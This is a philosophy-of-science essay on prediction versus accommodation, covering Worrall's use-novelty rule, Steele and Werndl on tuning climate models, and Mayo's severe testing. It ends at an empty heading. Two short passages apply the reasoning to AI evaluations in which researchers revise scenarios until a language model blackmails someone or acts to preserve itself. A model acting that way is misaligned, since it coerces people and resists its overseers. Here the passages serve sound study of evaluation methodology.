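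If creationism is true, the creationist has little choice but to adopt Gosse's version of it to fit the fossils, just as the wave theorist has to set the wavelength of sodium light at about 590 nanometers to fit the fringes. Neither the fossils nor the fringes give an outsider a reason to accept the general theory. But the wave theory had support from other evidence, such as its successful prediction of a bright spot in the middle of a round object's shadow. A physicist can therefore conclude that sodium light does have this wavelength, while the creationist can conclude only that Gosse's version is right if creationism is true.

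The planets provide an example in which the theory needs no fitting. Over many nights, Mars usually drifts eastward against the stars, but sometimes it stops, moves westward for a while and then turns east again, which is called retrogression. In the simplest model with the Earth at the center, Mars moves around a single circle and would never turn back. Astronomers in Ptolemy's tradition added a smaller circle, the epicycle, whose center travels around the main one, and chose its size and speed to match the observed retrogression.

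In Copernicus's system, the Earth and Mars both orbit the Sun, and the Earth completes its smaller orbit faster. Whenever the Earth overtakes Mars, Mars appears to move backward, as a slower car does to the people passing it. This backward motion, called retrogression, follows from the theory without any adjustment. Worrall concludes that it supports Copernicus's general theory unconditionally, even though astronomers had known about it for centuries, but gives only conditional support to the version of Ptolemy's theory with the right epicycles.

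Worrall adds two qualifications to this contrast. First, only the fact that planets sometimes move backward follows so easily from Copernicus's idea. To get their exact movements right, Copernicus also had to adjust his system and use multiple epicycles. Second, the epicycle led to a prediction that nobody had built into it. A planet on an epicycle is closest to the Earth while moving backward, so it should look brightest then. Observers can confirm this for some planets with the naked eye. By Worrall's standard, this is a genuine success for Ptolemy's theory, although he knows of no Ptolemaic astronomer who noticed it. It would not have been a reason to prefer Ptolemy's theory, because Copernicus's has the same consequence.

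The Copernican example relies on the idea that some evidence follows "naturally" from a theory, and this is a weak point. The claim that the Earth and Mars orbit the Sun does not entail retrogression, because Mars might also move on an epicycle that turns only when the Earth is overtaking it and exactly cancels the effect. Worrall calls this assumption monstrous, and nobody would disagree. But he explains what makes an assumption natural mainly through examples, and reasonable people could judge less extreme cases differently.

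### Dividing the data

Critics of the strict rule point to many cases in which scientists used data to build a theory and were right to think it well supported. Worrall replies by separating the data that settled an open question from the remaining data. In the nineteenth century, John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier tried to explain why the orbit of Uranus did not match Newton's theory as it stood. They assumed that the theory was right and that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated what that planet would have to be like. Astronomers then discovered Neptune. The irregularities in Uranus's orbit supported only the claim that, if Newton's theory was right, there was another planet, whereas the sighting of Neptune also supported the theory itself.

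Data can also settle a detail of a theory that isn't a number. Augustin Fresnel and François Arago found that the fringes from two slits disappear if plates polarize the two beams in opposite ways. Wave theorists had believed that light waves vibrate along their direction of travel. They now more or less had to infer that the waves vibrate across it. Someone who doubted the wave theory could dismiss this result. But William Rowan Hamilton worked out that waves of this kind should produce certain effects in crystals, and Humphrey Lloyd found them, which gave the skeptic a reason to reconsider.

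Worrall also considers swapping the roles of the two experiments. One physicist might use the two-slit result to fix the wavelength and then predict the single-slit result, while another does the reverse. Each uses one result and predicts the other, so the wave theory earns the same credit either way, which Worrall scores as one point. The rival theory that light consists of particles gets none, because its supporters could match both results only by adjusting it. An imaginary theory that entailed both results without any fitting would get two.

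Steele and Werndl (2016), in *Model-Selection Theory*, give an example where this accounting works exactly. Two model families predict a quantity $z$ from $x$ and $y$. The first has the form $z = ax + by + c$, and the second uses $y^2$ in place of $y$. Each has three free parameters, so three observations are enough to fix them.

| Observation | $x$ | $y$ | Observed $z$ | First family: $z = -2x + 4y$ | Second family: $z = -\frac{6}{7}x + \frac{4}{7}y^2 + \frac{32}{7}$ |
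|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 10 | 11.1 |

Both families match the first three observations perfectly, so those observations can't help to choose between them. The fourth observation fits the first family and refutes the second. Steele and Werndl regard this as a special case because it requires data without random error and two families that made the first three observations equally probable. With random error, no fixed number of observations completes the tuning, so the data can't be divided into observations used for tuning and observations used for testing.

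Worrall treats Howson's urn similarly. The draws support the estimate only if the proportion of black tickets stays the same. Hardly anyone would question that assumption, so the support seems unconditional. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, objects that an estimate of this kind has passed a demanding test. Worrall replies that a procedure is not a test if it could not have counted against the hypothesis it produced.

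Worrall's rule must also handle Musgrave's problem of the two scientists. Suppose one physicist uses a two-slit experiment to measure the wavelength of sodium light, and another guesses 590 nanometers by luck. It would be absurd if the experiment supported the guesser's theory more strongly. Worrall avoids this by looking at the theory instead of how each scientist arrived at it. The wave theory gives no reason to choose 590 nanometers, so anyone working from it systematically needs the data, and the experiment gives the guesser's theory no extra support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Worrall sometimes asks whether scientists needed the data to construct the theory, rather than whether they happened to use them.

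The same distinction deals with a case that Douglas and Magnus describe. A scientist secretly collects evidence, adjusts her theory to fit it, and then publicly predicts it. She repeats the experiment and gets the predicted result. By Worrall's standard, the repetition adds no support for her general theory if she needed that result to complete her specific one, though it may well show that the effect is reliable.

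Patrick Maher's reciter of coin flips fits the pattern too, because the reciter needs all 99 flips to fill in his sequence. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, Worrall examines Maher's argument that it may matter whether the theory or the evidence came first, and concludes that Maher's view is a less well formulated version of his own.

### Where the argument holds

The argument works best when a theory could have matched anything. Worrall's other favorite example is Immanuel Velikovsky, who claimed that a chunk of Jupiter had passed close to the Earth and caused events in the Old Testament, such as the parting of the Red Sea. Other peoples' records should also mention disasters on that scale. Where a people's records mentioned none, Velikovsky said that they had suffered collective amnesia. He could reconcile any combination of records and gaps with his theory, so the actual combination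 is no evidence for it.

The first fringe in the sodium experiment is a similar case. In the equation, $X/\sqrt{X^2 + D^2}$ always lies between 0 and 1, so any distance $X$ corresponds to some wavelength shorter than the gap between the slits. But the screen also shows a second bright fringe, which should lie about 11.8 millimeters from the center. If it were at 9 millimeters, no single wavelength would fit both fringes. One photograph therefore contains both the data that fix the wavelength and some data that test the theory. A reader who dismissed the whole photograph because the physicist had used it would lose evidence. Worrall can agree, since he can separate the two fringes as he separates two experiments. His rule then applies only to the first fringe, which the theory would have matched wherever it fell.

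Many theories are flexible but cannot fit every result. In the invented climate example, the model with 1.4 °C of greenhouse warming can match any smaller figure, but it could not match a record of 2 °C. The observed 1 °C therefore fixes the aerosol effect, but the model could also have failed to match the observed warming. Because there is only one number, nobody can set part of it aside as a test. Worrall's two categories handle this kind of case badly, because the support for the general model seems small but not zero.

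Worrall openly assumes that the general theory is already accepted when he discusses conditional support. He doesn't assume this everywhere, because he also allows a general theory to earn its first support through independent predictions and results that need no fitting. The rule can't provide the credibility that a theory had before the tuning began, and in practice a great deal depends on it.

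Suppose a reader thinks the wave theory is 90% likely and considers 100 wavelengths for sodium light equally plausible. Each version of the theory then starts at 0.9%. After the measurement only the 590-nanometer version survives, and on Worrall's account it rises to 90% while the wave theory stays at 90%. If the reader gives creationism 0.1% and considers 100 versions of it equally plausible, Gosse's version rises from 0.001% to 0.1%. Both specific versions become 100 times more probable, but the general theories keep their original probabilities only if their rivals made the data exactly as probable as they did. Bayesian critics such as Howson, Gerhard Schurz, and Steele and Werndl, who measure support by changes in probability, can object that nothing guarantees this.

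Worrall also restricts his account to deterministic theories, which, together with other assumptions, entail a definite result. A hypothesis about a language model usually implies only that some behavior is more or less likely, so his account has to be extended to cover constructed scenarios.

The disposition that the researchers suspect, such as a drive to preserve itself, can be treated as the general theory, and the situation that triggers it as the open parameter. The researchers don't know beforehand which situation will trigger it, so they keep revising the scenario until the model blackmails someone. By Worrall's rule, the result supports the claim that if the model has this disposition, this situation triggers it. It doesn't support the claim that the model has the disposition, because after every run without blackmail the researchers could say that they had not yet found the right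 situation. The result still shows that the model blackmails someone in at least one scenario. To support the claim about the disposition, the researchers would have to predict what a model with that disposition would do in a situation that played no part in the revisions, and then find that the model does it.

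## Steele and Werndl's case that climate models can be tuned and confirmed by the same data

In the IPCC's 2007 assessment, the climate scientists David Randall and Richard Wood stated a stricter rule than Worrall's. If modelers have tuned a model to represent an observed quantity well, "the agreement with that observation cannot be used to build confidence in that model." Anderson and colleagues had warned in 2003 that scientists risk circular reasoning when they derive the strength of aerosol cooling from the temperature record and then test their models against the same record. In 2000, Rodhe and colleagues had gone further, recommending that simulations of climate change generally include only influences whose size scientists had worked out from basic physics and chemistry.

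Steele and Werndl responded to statements like these in their 2013 paper. They argue that the rule doesn't follow from the logic of evidence, at least if the likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence. In their view, tuning is an ordinary comparison of hypotheses, and the data used for tuning can also raise the probability of the whole model family.

### How climate modelers tune

*The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning* (Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2014 survey of 23 modeling centers, 22 of which said they adjusted parameters. The most common target was the balance between the energy reaching the planet and the energy leaving it, which 70% of the centers rated as decisive. An error of one watt per square meter in this balance shifts the simulated global temperature by roughly 0.5 to 1.5 °C. Clouds cool the planet by about 20 watts per square meter, and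 scientists know that figure only to within several watts, so modelers mostly adjust the cloud parameters. Several models, for example, have a parameter for how fast ice crystals fall. If the crystals fall faster, there are fewer ice clouds, so the planet absorbs more sunlight and loses more heat.

The centers disagreed about using past warming as a target. About 35% rated it very important or decisive, while 30% would not consider it at all during development. Some modelers want to keep the temperature record as an independent test, and others think it is too valuable a constraint to leave out. Readers often can't tell which policy a center followed. The organizers of the large set of simulations behind the IPCC's fifth assessment did not require centers to describe their tuning. Hourdin and colleagues suspect that many modelers see tuning as "an unavoidable but dirty part of climate modeling"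 and fear that describing it would help people who dispute climate projections.

A simple formula shows how modelers can trade greenhouse warming against aerosol cooling and still match the record. The temperature change over the industrial era is approximately

$$\Delta T \approx \frac{F}{\kappa + \alpha}$$

Here $F$ is the forcing, the net extra heat from greenhouse gases, aerosols and other influences, in watts per square meter. For each degree of warming, the deep ocean takes up $\kappa$ watts per square meter and the planet sheds $\alpha$ more to space. A model with a small $\alpha$ has a high climate sensitivity, which is the eventual warming after carbon dioxide doubles. In the models in use when the survey appeared, $\kappa + \alpha$ averaged about 2. The forcing in 2003 was about 1.7, which gives 0.85 °C of warming.

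Two models that both have a $\kappa$ of 0.7 can match the past warming of 0.85 °C with different values of $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is 1.8, the model needs a forcing of about 2.1. If $\alpha$ is 0.8, it needs only about 1.3, which the modeler can get by making the aerosol cooling stronger. A doubling of carbon dioxide adds about 3.7 watts per square metre, so the first model eventually warms by about 2 °C and the second by about 4.6 °C. In 2007 Jeffrey Kiehl found that, in a group of real models, those with a high sensitivity tended to have a small total forcing. This could mean that some modelers had tuned to the warming, knowingly or not, although the pattern was less clear in the next generation of models.

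Mauritsen and Roeckner (2020), in *Tuning the MPI‐ESM1.2 Global Climate Model*, describe a case of open, deliberate tuning. In 2013 their team at the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Hamburg corrected several programming errors in its atmosphere model. The corrected version had a climate sensitivity of about 7 °C, twice that of its predecessor, because low clouds over the tropics disappeared quickly as the simulated climate warmed. The predecessor had already warmed more than the real world. The team didn't want to bring the errors back and could not adjust aerosol cooling at the time, so they decided to lower the sensitivity to about 3 °C to improve the match with the temperature record.

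Measuring sensitivity properly requires a coupled model of the atmosphere and oceans, which takes weeks or months to reach a steady state. The team instead ran the atmosphere alone overnight, once with a normal sea surface and once with the sea 4 °C warmer, and estimated the sensitivity from the change in the energy balance. Making shallow clouds mix with the surrounding air ten times faster removed most of the excess sensitivity. After other changes the estimate rose again to nearly 5 °C, and a full run gave 4.8 °C. The next version had sea ice that was too thin and too little rain on tropical land. A change to another kind of low cloud finally allowed a compromise, with a sensitivity of about 2.8 °C. On average, 100 simulations with the finished atmosphere follow the observed temperatures very closely.

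By Randall and Wood's rule, this agreement gives nobody a reason for confidence in the model, because the team was aiming for it.

### Tuning as a comparison of instances

Steele and Werndl follow the philosopher Wendy Parker in asking whether a climate model is adequate for a stated purpose, since nobody expects a model to be right in every detail. For example, a hypothesis might be that a model will predict the change in average surface temperature over the next fifty years to within 0.5 °C under a given emissions scenario. The hypothesis must also include an assumption about errors. If errors are random and follow a bell curve, every instance of a model family gives the observations some probability, so no observation can strictly rule an instance out.

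Steele and Werndl use the example of a family of lines, $y = at + b$, where $a$ and $b$ can each be 1, 2, 3 or 4, giving 16 instances. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 1 and the observations at times 1, 2 and 3 are 3, 5 and 7. The probability of these data under any one instance is proportional to $e^{-S/2}$, where $S$ is the sum of squared differences between prediction and observation. The table shows the three best-fitting lines and the two best-fitting instances of a second family, the curves $y = at^2 + b$, with the same 16 combinations of $a$ and $b$.

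| Instance | Predictions | $S$ | $e^{-S/2}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line, $a=2$, $b=1$ | 3, 5, 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Line, $a=1$, $b=3$ | 4, 5, 6 | 2 | 0.37 |
| Line, $a=2$, $b=2$ | 4, 6, 8 | 3 | 0.22 |
| Curve, $a=1$, $b=1$ | 2, 5, 10 | 10 | 0.0067 |
| Curve, $a=1$, $b=2$ | 3, 6, 11 | 17 | 0.0002 |

A scientist who is sure the truth is a line, and initially considered all 16 lines equally probable, should now give the best one a probability of 57% and the next best 21%. Tuning here means choosing values for $a$ and $b$, which consists entirely of comparing hypotheses in light of the data. Steele and Werndl call this double-counting I, in which the same data are used to tune a family and to confirm some of its instances relative to others. They expect this to be uncontroversial, and Worrall also accepts that data can support one version of a theory over another. The name is slightly misleading, because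 the scientist uses each observation only once.

### When tuning also favors one family over another

Double-counting II is the disputed practice. Here the data that tune a family also confirm the family itself relative to another family. To see whether they can, one needs the probability of the data under a family whose parameters are still open. For the line, $L$, it is

$$\Pr(E \mid L) = \sum_{a,b} \Pr(E \mid L_{a,b})\,\Pr(L_{a,b} \mid L)$$

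This is an average over all the instances, each weighted by how probable it was before the data came in, assuming that some line is right. The same formula applies to the curve.

With equal weights of 1/16, the average of $e^{-S/2}$ is 0.110 for the line and 0.00043 for the curve. (The full probabilities include a constant that cancels in the ratio.) The data therefore favor the line by about 253 to 1. The line's best values, $a=2$ and $b=1$, were found from the same three observations, so the data both tuned the family and confirmed it. Comparing only the best line with the best curve would give 148 to 1. Averaging gives a higher ratio because several other lines come fairly close to the data and hardly any of the other curves do.

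This result wasn't guaranteed, because observations of 2, 5 and 10 would have favored the curve by about 33 to 1. Giere's complaint about data that had no chance of refuting a hypothesis doesn't apply, because the line could have done worse even after the scientist tuned both families as well as possible.

The ratio of 253 to 1 depends heavily on which parameter values are allowed, though. If $a$ and $b$ may also take half values, from 0.5 to 4, in both families, the curve with $a=0.5$ and $b=2.5$ predicts 3, 4.5 and 7. That is almost a perfect match, and the ratio drops to about 2.6 to 1. Most of the original advantage came from assuming that no such curve was possible. The original ratio stands if there were good scientific reasons for this assumption, but it means very little if someone made the assumption for convenience.

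The average also depends on how easily a family can fit the data. Suppose the curve keeps its original 16 instances while $a$ and $b$ in the line can each be any whole number from 1 to 20. The best line still fits perfectly, but it is now one of 400, most of which fit very badly, and the ratio falls from 253 to about 10. Matching the actual result confirms a family less if the family could have matched many other results. The intuition against double-counting is right about this, and the formula accounts for it without ruling out using the data twice.

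A family can also gain support because its successful instances were more plausible to begin with. The two invented models match the observed warming if aerosols cancel 0.4 °C in the first and 0.9 °C in the second. If physicists, leaving the temperature record aside, consider 0.4 three times as probable as 0.9, then the record favors the first model by 3 to 1, although both match it exactly. Worrall's two categories did not handle this case well, but here the strength of the support has a definite value.

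The same consideration applies to one American climate model, which produced too little warming over the twentieth century because its aerosols had a strong cooling effect on clouds. According to Hourdin and colleagues, later tests showed that the model warmed more realistically if cloud droplets turned into rain at a smaller size, but that size was below what observations support. An instance of the model therefore matches the warming, but it had a low probability to start with, so it adds little to the average for its family.

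Worrall's way of dividing the data doesn't work in the line example, because all three observations change the probabilities of all 16 lines. Steele and Werndl add that a scientist who divided the data anyway would throw away information about the parameters.

### The aerosol studies

Steele and Werndl claim that climate scientists already practice double-counting II, regardless of what they say about it. Their main example is a 2002 study by Harvey and Kaufmann, who simulated the warming of the past two and a half centuries with two sets of models, one with only human influences on the climate and one that also included natural influences. Each set contained many model instances, with aerosol forcings from 0 to −3 watts per square meter and climate sensitivities from 1 to 5 °C. The evidence was surface temperature records for the globe, each hemisphere and the difference between the hemispheres.

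Harvey and Kaufmann found the instance that matched the records best, then used a statistical test to find the others that did not do significantly worse. All of these successful instances included natural influences, so Harvey and Kaufmann concluded that models with both kinds of influence describe the past better than models with human influences alone. The successful instances also had aerosol forcings between 0 and −1.5, so the same records cut the likely range in half.

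Steele and Werndl reconstruct Harvey and Kaufmann's study as a Bayesian calculation, though Harvey and Kaufmann didn't present it as one. Steele and Werndl admit that the study's assumptions about model error are unclear. They suppose, for example, that the records are nine times as probable under the successful instances as under the rest. The ratio between the two families would also depend on how many instances were successful. If half the instances with natural influences were successful and all the unsuccessful ones did about equally badly, it would be 5 to 1. If only a tenth were successful, it would be 1.8 to 1. The study favors natural and human influences together, but the list of successful instances isn't enough to determine how strongly.

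The second example uses two studies by Knutti and colleagues, from 2002 and 2003, that aimed to predict temperatures up to 2100. The earlier study used five representations of the ocean, while the later one used ten different ones and also modeled the carbon cycle, which determines how much of the carbon dioxide that people emit stays in the air. Both tuned climate sensitivity and indirect aerosol forcing (the part that works through clouds) to past surface and ocean temperatures. A model instance counted as consistent if its average error stayed below a fixed limit, and all consistent instances counted as fitting equally well. The likelihood of a model family therefore depends only on how much of its initial probability belongs to consistent instances.

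In both model families, the data put the indirect aerosol forcing between about −1.5 and 0.2 with a probability of roughly 90%. The data tuned both families but favored neither, as Worrall would expect. Steele and Werndl then ask what would have followed if the 2002 models had needed a forcing between −2.7 and −1. Before looking at the temperatures, Knutti and colleagues had given the forcing a bell-shaped distribution centered on −1 with a standard deviation of 1. This distribution makes the later models' range more plausible, so the data would have confirmed the later family relative to the earlier one, but only slightly. The distribution gives about 58% of its probability to the later models' range and about 46% to the earlier models' hypothetical range, a ratio of about 1.3 to 1 if one ignores climate sensitivity. This kind of evidence counts heavily against a family only if the family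 relies on quite implausible parameter values.

In a newer example, Mauritsen and Roeckner used a much simpler model to estimate how their finished model would have done with a sensitivity of 7 °C. It would have warmed about 0.5 °C more than the world did. When they increased the aerosol cooling from 0.65 to about 1.5 watts per square meter, the total warming came out about right, but the simulated temperatures were too low from the 1960s to the early 2000s. Aerosol cooling grew until the 1970s and then changed little, while greenhouse warming kept rising, so the two can't cancel out evenly over time.

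The record that guided the tuning therefore also counts against one rival to the tuned model. The team compared its simulations with the whole temperature curve, and it is hard to say which features of the curve influenced a process that lasted for months. A follower of Worrall could say that the team used only the total warming and that the timing was a separate test, but this uncertainty makes that claim harder to defend. The likelihood calculation works without settling which features were used, but it requires a complete list of rivals, and one has not been ruled out. Mauritsen and Roeckner note that high sensitivity could still match the record if the geographical pattern of warming had temporarily held temperatures down more than their model assumes.

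### Where the data fail to confirm

Steele and Werndl concede that, in many cases, past data may give tuned climate models little or no support. They think this is due to other problems that scientists have mistaken for double-counting.

Old evidence is one of them. A detective finds an expensive earring and some strands of hair at a murder scene and judges that the rich lady visiting the manor is the most likely culprit. He has already used the earring and the hair to reach that judgment, so he can't cite them again to make her guilt more probable. Climate scientists may likewise have set their initial probabilities with the temperature record in mind. The Hamburg team chose a target sensitivity of 3 °C partly because an earlier model with a sensitivity of 3.5 °C had warmed too much. Anyone who took that target as an initial estimate and then updated it on past warming would count some of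 the warming twice.

Old evidence can also affect the choice of model families. Modelers drop model structures that have no prospect of matching the record and add processes that improve the match, so the published families have already been selected partly for their fit. Steele and Werndl reply that one can still ask how probable each hypothesis would have been if nobody had known the evidence. They admit that philosophers disagree about what these probabilities mean and that it may be tricky to decide how much probability the surviving families should share. They deny that keeping separate data for tuning and testing is the remedy. They seem to dismiss it too quickly, because data that nobody had seen can't have influenced anyone's initial probabilities. A scientist who tests on such data doesn't have to reconstruct what people would have believed without the evidence.

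A model can also fail to gain support because past data are irrelevant to its claims about the future. Suppose each hypothesis specifies a line the climate will follow after some future date, but is compatible with any line before then. Past observations are then equally probable under all the hypotheses, so every likelihood ratio is 1 and the data can't be used to tune or confirm the model. Stainforth and colleagues took a position like this in 2007, writing that statements about the future climate concern "a never before experienced state of the system." Other climate scientists, including Knutti and colleagues, think that past temperatures do constrain future ones. Setting aside half of the past record for testing wouldn't settle this disagreement, because both halves would be irrelevant if Stainforth and colleagues are right.

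The hardest of these problems arises when someone wants to know whether the evidence supports a family outright, instead of only in comparison with another. The rival is then the claim that the family is wrong, and its likelihood is an average over every alternative, including the ones nobody has thought of. Philosophers call the hypothesis "none of the above" the catch-all. If $M$ is the family, $N$ a named rival and $C$ the catch-all, the likelihood of the alternatives is

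$$\Pr(E \mid \neg M) = \Pr(E \mid N)\,\Pr(N \mid \neg M) + \Pr(E \mid C)\,\Pr(C \mid \neg M)$$

Suppose $M$ gives the evidence a probability of 0.2 and $N$ gives it 0.05, and that $N$ and the catch-all $C$ are equally probable if $M$ is wrong. If the evidence is practically impossible under $C$, it favors $M$ over its negation by 8 to 1. If $C$ also gives it 0.2, the ratio falls to 1.6 to 1, and if $C$ gives it more than 0.35, the evidence counts against $M$. Nobody can work out how probable a temperature record would be under a theory that doesn't exist yet. The evidence favors $M$ over $N$ by 4 to 1 in every case.

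Climate scientists have a particular reason to take the catch-all seriously. Their models reproduce changes in temperature much better than absolute temperatures, which they get wrong by several degrees in many regions. Many scientists suspect that the models leave out processes that could matter more in a warmer world. Knutti and colleagues seem to have held in their 2003 study that their model gained credibility because it fitted the data very well and could easily have failed to. Steele and Werndl point out that this conclusion needs an estimate of how well the catch-all would have fitted the data, which the study doesn't supply.

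### Howson, Schurz and Frisch

Colin Howson had published a similar Bayesian criticism of the ban on double-counting in 1988. His example, in which 620 of 1,000 tickets drawn from an urn are black, is a good test of what Steele and Werndl added. Suppose every proportion of black tickets in the urn was equally plausible before the draws. Averaged over these proportions, every count from 0 to 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 1,001. The count of 620 then strongly confirms a proportion of about 62% over, say, 50%. It also confirms the family of hypotheses covering every possible proportion over the single hypothesis of exactly half, by more than 100 billion to 1. But it does not favor the family over the hypothesis that someone rigged the draws to produce a total picked at random between 0 and 1,000, which also gives every count a probability of 1 in 1,001.

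In a 2014 paper, Gerhard Schurz proposed a reconciliation based on cases like the last one. As Steele and Werndl report his view, Worrall's examples all involve a general theory that scientists could have fitted successfully to any possible data. A fit to the actual data then can't raise the theory's probability, so Worrall is right about these examples. If the theory could not have been fitted to some possible data, a successful fit does count in its favor, and Schurz would call the actual data use-novel even though scientists used them in the tuning. Werndl's *What constitutes evidence and its role in calibration and confirmation* gives an extreme example of the first situation. A polynomial with 100 free parameters will fit any 100 observations, so tuning it to those observations doesn't confirm it.

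Steele and Werndl think much depends on what "successfully fitted" means. The best instance may fit any data perfectly, yet some data may be matched only by implausible instances, as in the example with aerosols that cancel 0.4 or 0.9 °C. All possible data are equally probable under a theory only if good fits are equally common and equally plausible in every case. Many flexible models won't meet that condition.

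Steele and Werndl's special case, in which scientists use three observations to fix the parameters and a fourth to choose between two families, depends on a similar condition. If each family began with 1,000 equally probable instances and only one in each fit the first three observations, those observations had a probability of 1 in 1,000 under both families and favor neither. But if scientists had given the instance that fit in the first family a prior probability of 1 in 100, the three tuning observations alone would favor that family by 10 to 1.

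In 2015 the philosopher Mathias Frisch replied to Steele and Werndl in defence of the climate scientists. He argued for a weak form of predictivism, in which predictions have an advantage only in some cases, including model tuning. Accepting this view doesn't require a ban on double-counting. Hourdin and colleagues warn that tuning to a handful of measurements can give a model the right results for the wrong reasons, with errors in one part hiding errors in another. A match obtained this way is poor evidence that the model represents the climate's main processes correctly, and a successful prediction of something the model was not tuned to match would be better evidence.

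A Bayesian can answer that the average already accounts for such errors. The instances with canceling errors belong to the family too, and if they match the record as well as the sound instances do, the record is no reason to prefer the sound ones. This is correct in principle, but using it requires knowing roughly what share of the instances would have matched and how plausible they were. Climate modelers can rarely find out, since a single coupled version takes weeks or months to settle, and readers usually see only the instance the modelers kept. A prediction that nobody tuned for is much easier to interpret. Steele and Werndl are right that tuning data can confirm a model, but Frisch's conclusion is still good advice for a reader who can't reconstruct the average.

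Suppose researchers revise a scenario until a language model acts to preserve itself, and want to know whether it has a drive to do so or merely continues the story as the text suggests. On Steele and Werndl's view, they needn't discard the results that led them to revise the scenario, but they have to ask how probable each hypothesis makes the whole record, including the versions in which the model behaved well. If a strong drive should have shown itself in the early versions, its absence there counts against that hypothesis and has to be weighed together with the final result. If both hypotheses make the record equally probable, it doesn't help to decide between them. The researchers also need independent evidence of which situations should trigger the behavior, because a drive that any situation might trigger gains very little support from appearing in one.

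## Rules that judge the procedure: severe testing, cross-validation and penalties for flexibility

Averaging over a model family, as Steele and Werndl do, requires a prior probability for every instance, and readers often have no good way to choose these. Other philosophers and statisticians avoid priors and ask how often the method used to arrive at a hypothesis would lead to a false one. On this view, two hypotheses that fit their data equally well can deserve different amounts of trust if one came from a careful measurement and the other from a long search for anything that would fit.

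### Mayo's severity requirement

Deborah Mayo, who objected to Worrall's treatment of the urn, has developed the best-known version of this idea. Mayo (2008), in *How to Discount Double-Counting When It Counts*, sets two conditions for a hypothesis to pass a severe test. The data must fit the hypothesis, and the test must have had a very high probability of producing a worse fit if the hypothesis were false. Severity is that probability. If a test would favor a false hypothesis 3% of the time, a hypothesis that passes has a severity of 97%.

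Severity describes how well the test catches a particular error, so the 97% is not the probability that the hypothesis is true. Mayo deliberately leaves out how plausible the hypothesis was before the test.

By this standard, it doesn't matter in itself whether someone used the data to construct the hypothesis. Mayo (1996), in *Severe Tests and Novel Evidence*, gives the example of the February 1993 World Trade Center bombing in New York. Within 24 hours, nineteen callers had claimed responsibility, but they had little credibility because the news was already out. Less than a week later, investigators found an identification number on a piece of a truck and traced it to the man who had rented the van. Both the callers and the investigators fitted a name to facts they already had. But anyone could have called, whether or not they had planted the bomb, while the number would hardly have led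 to this man if someone else had rented the van.

DNA evidence works in a similar way. Police use a sample from a crime scene to find a suspect, then cite the match as evidence against him. Suppose an unrelated person has a one in a billion chance of matching the sample, and the police compare it with a million stored profiles. If the culprit is not among them, the search will still produce a match in about one case in a thousand. If the sample is damaged and one person in 100,000 would match it, the same search will turn up about ten innocent people. The police fit the hypothesis to the data in both cases, but only the first search gives good evidence.

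Mayo's statistical example is the confidence interval. Suppose someone weighs a package 25 times on a scale whose random errors have a standard deviation of 10 grams. The average should lie within 4 grams of the true weight about 95% of the time. If the average is 503 grams, they infer that the package weighs between 499 and 507 grams. The interval was built around the data, so it was certain to fit them. Yet anyone who follows this procedure will be wrong only about 5% of the time, whatever the packages weigh.

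In a contrasting example from Mayo, researchers hunt for differences between breast-fed and bottle-fed children on 20 measures, including diabetes, blood pressure and psychological problems. One difference, in psychological problems, is large enough that chance alone would produce it only 5% of the time. The researchers report it and ignore the other 19 measures. If feeding made no difference to anything and the measures were independent, the chance of finding no such difference would be $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%, so the search would find something to report about 64% of the time. Mayo puts the severity of the reported finding at about 36%, whereas a single comparison chosen beforehand would have had a severity of 95%.

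Collecting more data until the result looks right causes the same trouble. A researcher who keeps adding observations until the 95% confidence interval for an effect excludes zero will eventually get there, even if the true effect is zero. Someone who checks after each of five equal batches will wrongly exclude zero about 14% of the time instead of 5%.

Many Bayesians reject this reasoning. If one researcher plans the sample size and another stops when they like the result, but both end up with the same observations, the likelihood ratio between two fixed hypotheses is the same. Critics complain that Mayo's approach makes evidence depend on the experimenter's intentions, which the statistician Leonard Savage described as "locked up in his head." Mayo replies that stopping rules and searches change how often a test goes wrong, which is as objective a fact about the test as its sample size.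 The critics' objection is stronger for stopping rules than for the search through 20 factors, because the researchers in that case also left out 19 results that any Bayesian would want to see.

The disagreement extends to Karl Popper's demand for severe tests, which inspired Mayo's. Rubin (2025) argues that the inflated error rate matters for severity in Mayo's sense but not in Popper's, which centers on the theory. Rubin concludes that preregistration can help readers judge severity only in Mayo's sense.

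Severity also distinguishes between ways of rescuing a theory. Velikovsky would have blamed collective amnesia for a gap in any people's records whether or not they had forgotten anything, so Mayo gives his explanation minimal severity. She contrasts it with the solar eclipse of 1919, when one set of photographs from Sobral in Brazil seemed to contradict Einstein's prediction about the bending of starlight. Analysts concluded from the photographs themselves that the sun's heat had distorted the telescope's mirror. This rescued Einstein's theory, but the analysts had methods for detecting such distortion that would probably not have found it if the mirror had been sound.

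### Worrall's reply

Mayo (2014), in *Some surprising facts about (the problem of) surprising facts*, reads Worrall as also wanting severe tests, but believing that data cannot severely test a hypothesis built to fit them. She recalls changing her own mind about this over a dent in her 1976 Camaro. She searched near the site of the accident for a car whose tail fin matched the dent, and the police had the driver back it into hers again. The fin fitted perfectly and had silver paint chips on it. The dent had led her to the driver and was also good evidence against him. Alan Musgrave, who had raised the problem of the two scientists, agreed that the case broke the use-novelty rule.

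Mayo also denies that novel data are enough. She cites the physicist Steven Weinberg, who observed that when a theorist makes a true prediction, the experimenter who checks it knows what result to expect. The experimenter can then shade the measurement toward the prediction, much as a theorist can adjust a theory to fit a measurement. Dellsén (2021), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, argues that accommodated data have the advantage of being less likely to be manipulated or fabricated, since nobody can doctor a measurement to suit a theory that doesn't exist yet.

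In *Error, tests and theory confirmation*, Worrall (2010) still required use-novel data. He can answer Mayo's examples with his distinction between conditional and unconditional support. If we assume that a car hit the Camaro, the dent shows which one, and if we assume that the scale's errors are random, the interval shows what the package weighs. Neither procedure put its assumption at risk, so neither was a test by the standard he applied to the urn.

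Steele and Werndl think that Mayo partly misses Worrall's question, which is whether data favor one general theory over a competitor. The police wanted to know who hit the Camaro, and for that they needed only what Worrall calls conditional support, which takes a general assumption for granted. His distinction matters in practice when that assumption is itself in doubt. Even then, Mayo would agree with him that a match doesn't support the general theory if tuning was sure to produce it, because she would call that an insevere test.

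### Hitchcock and Sober's doubt

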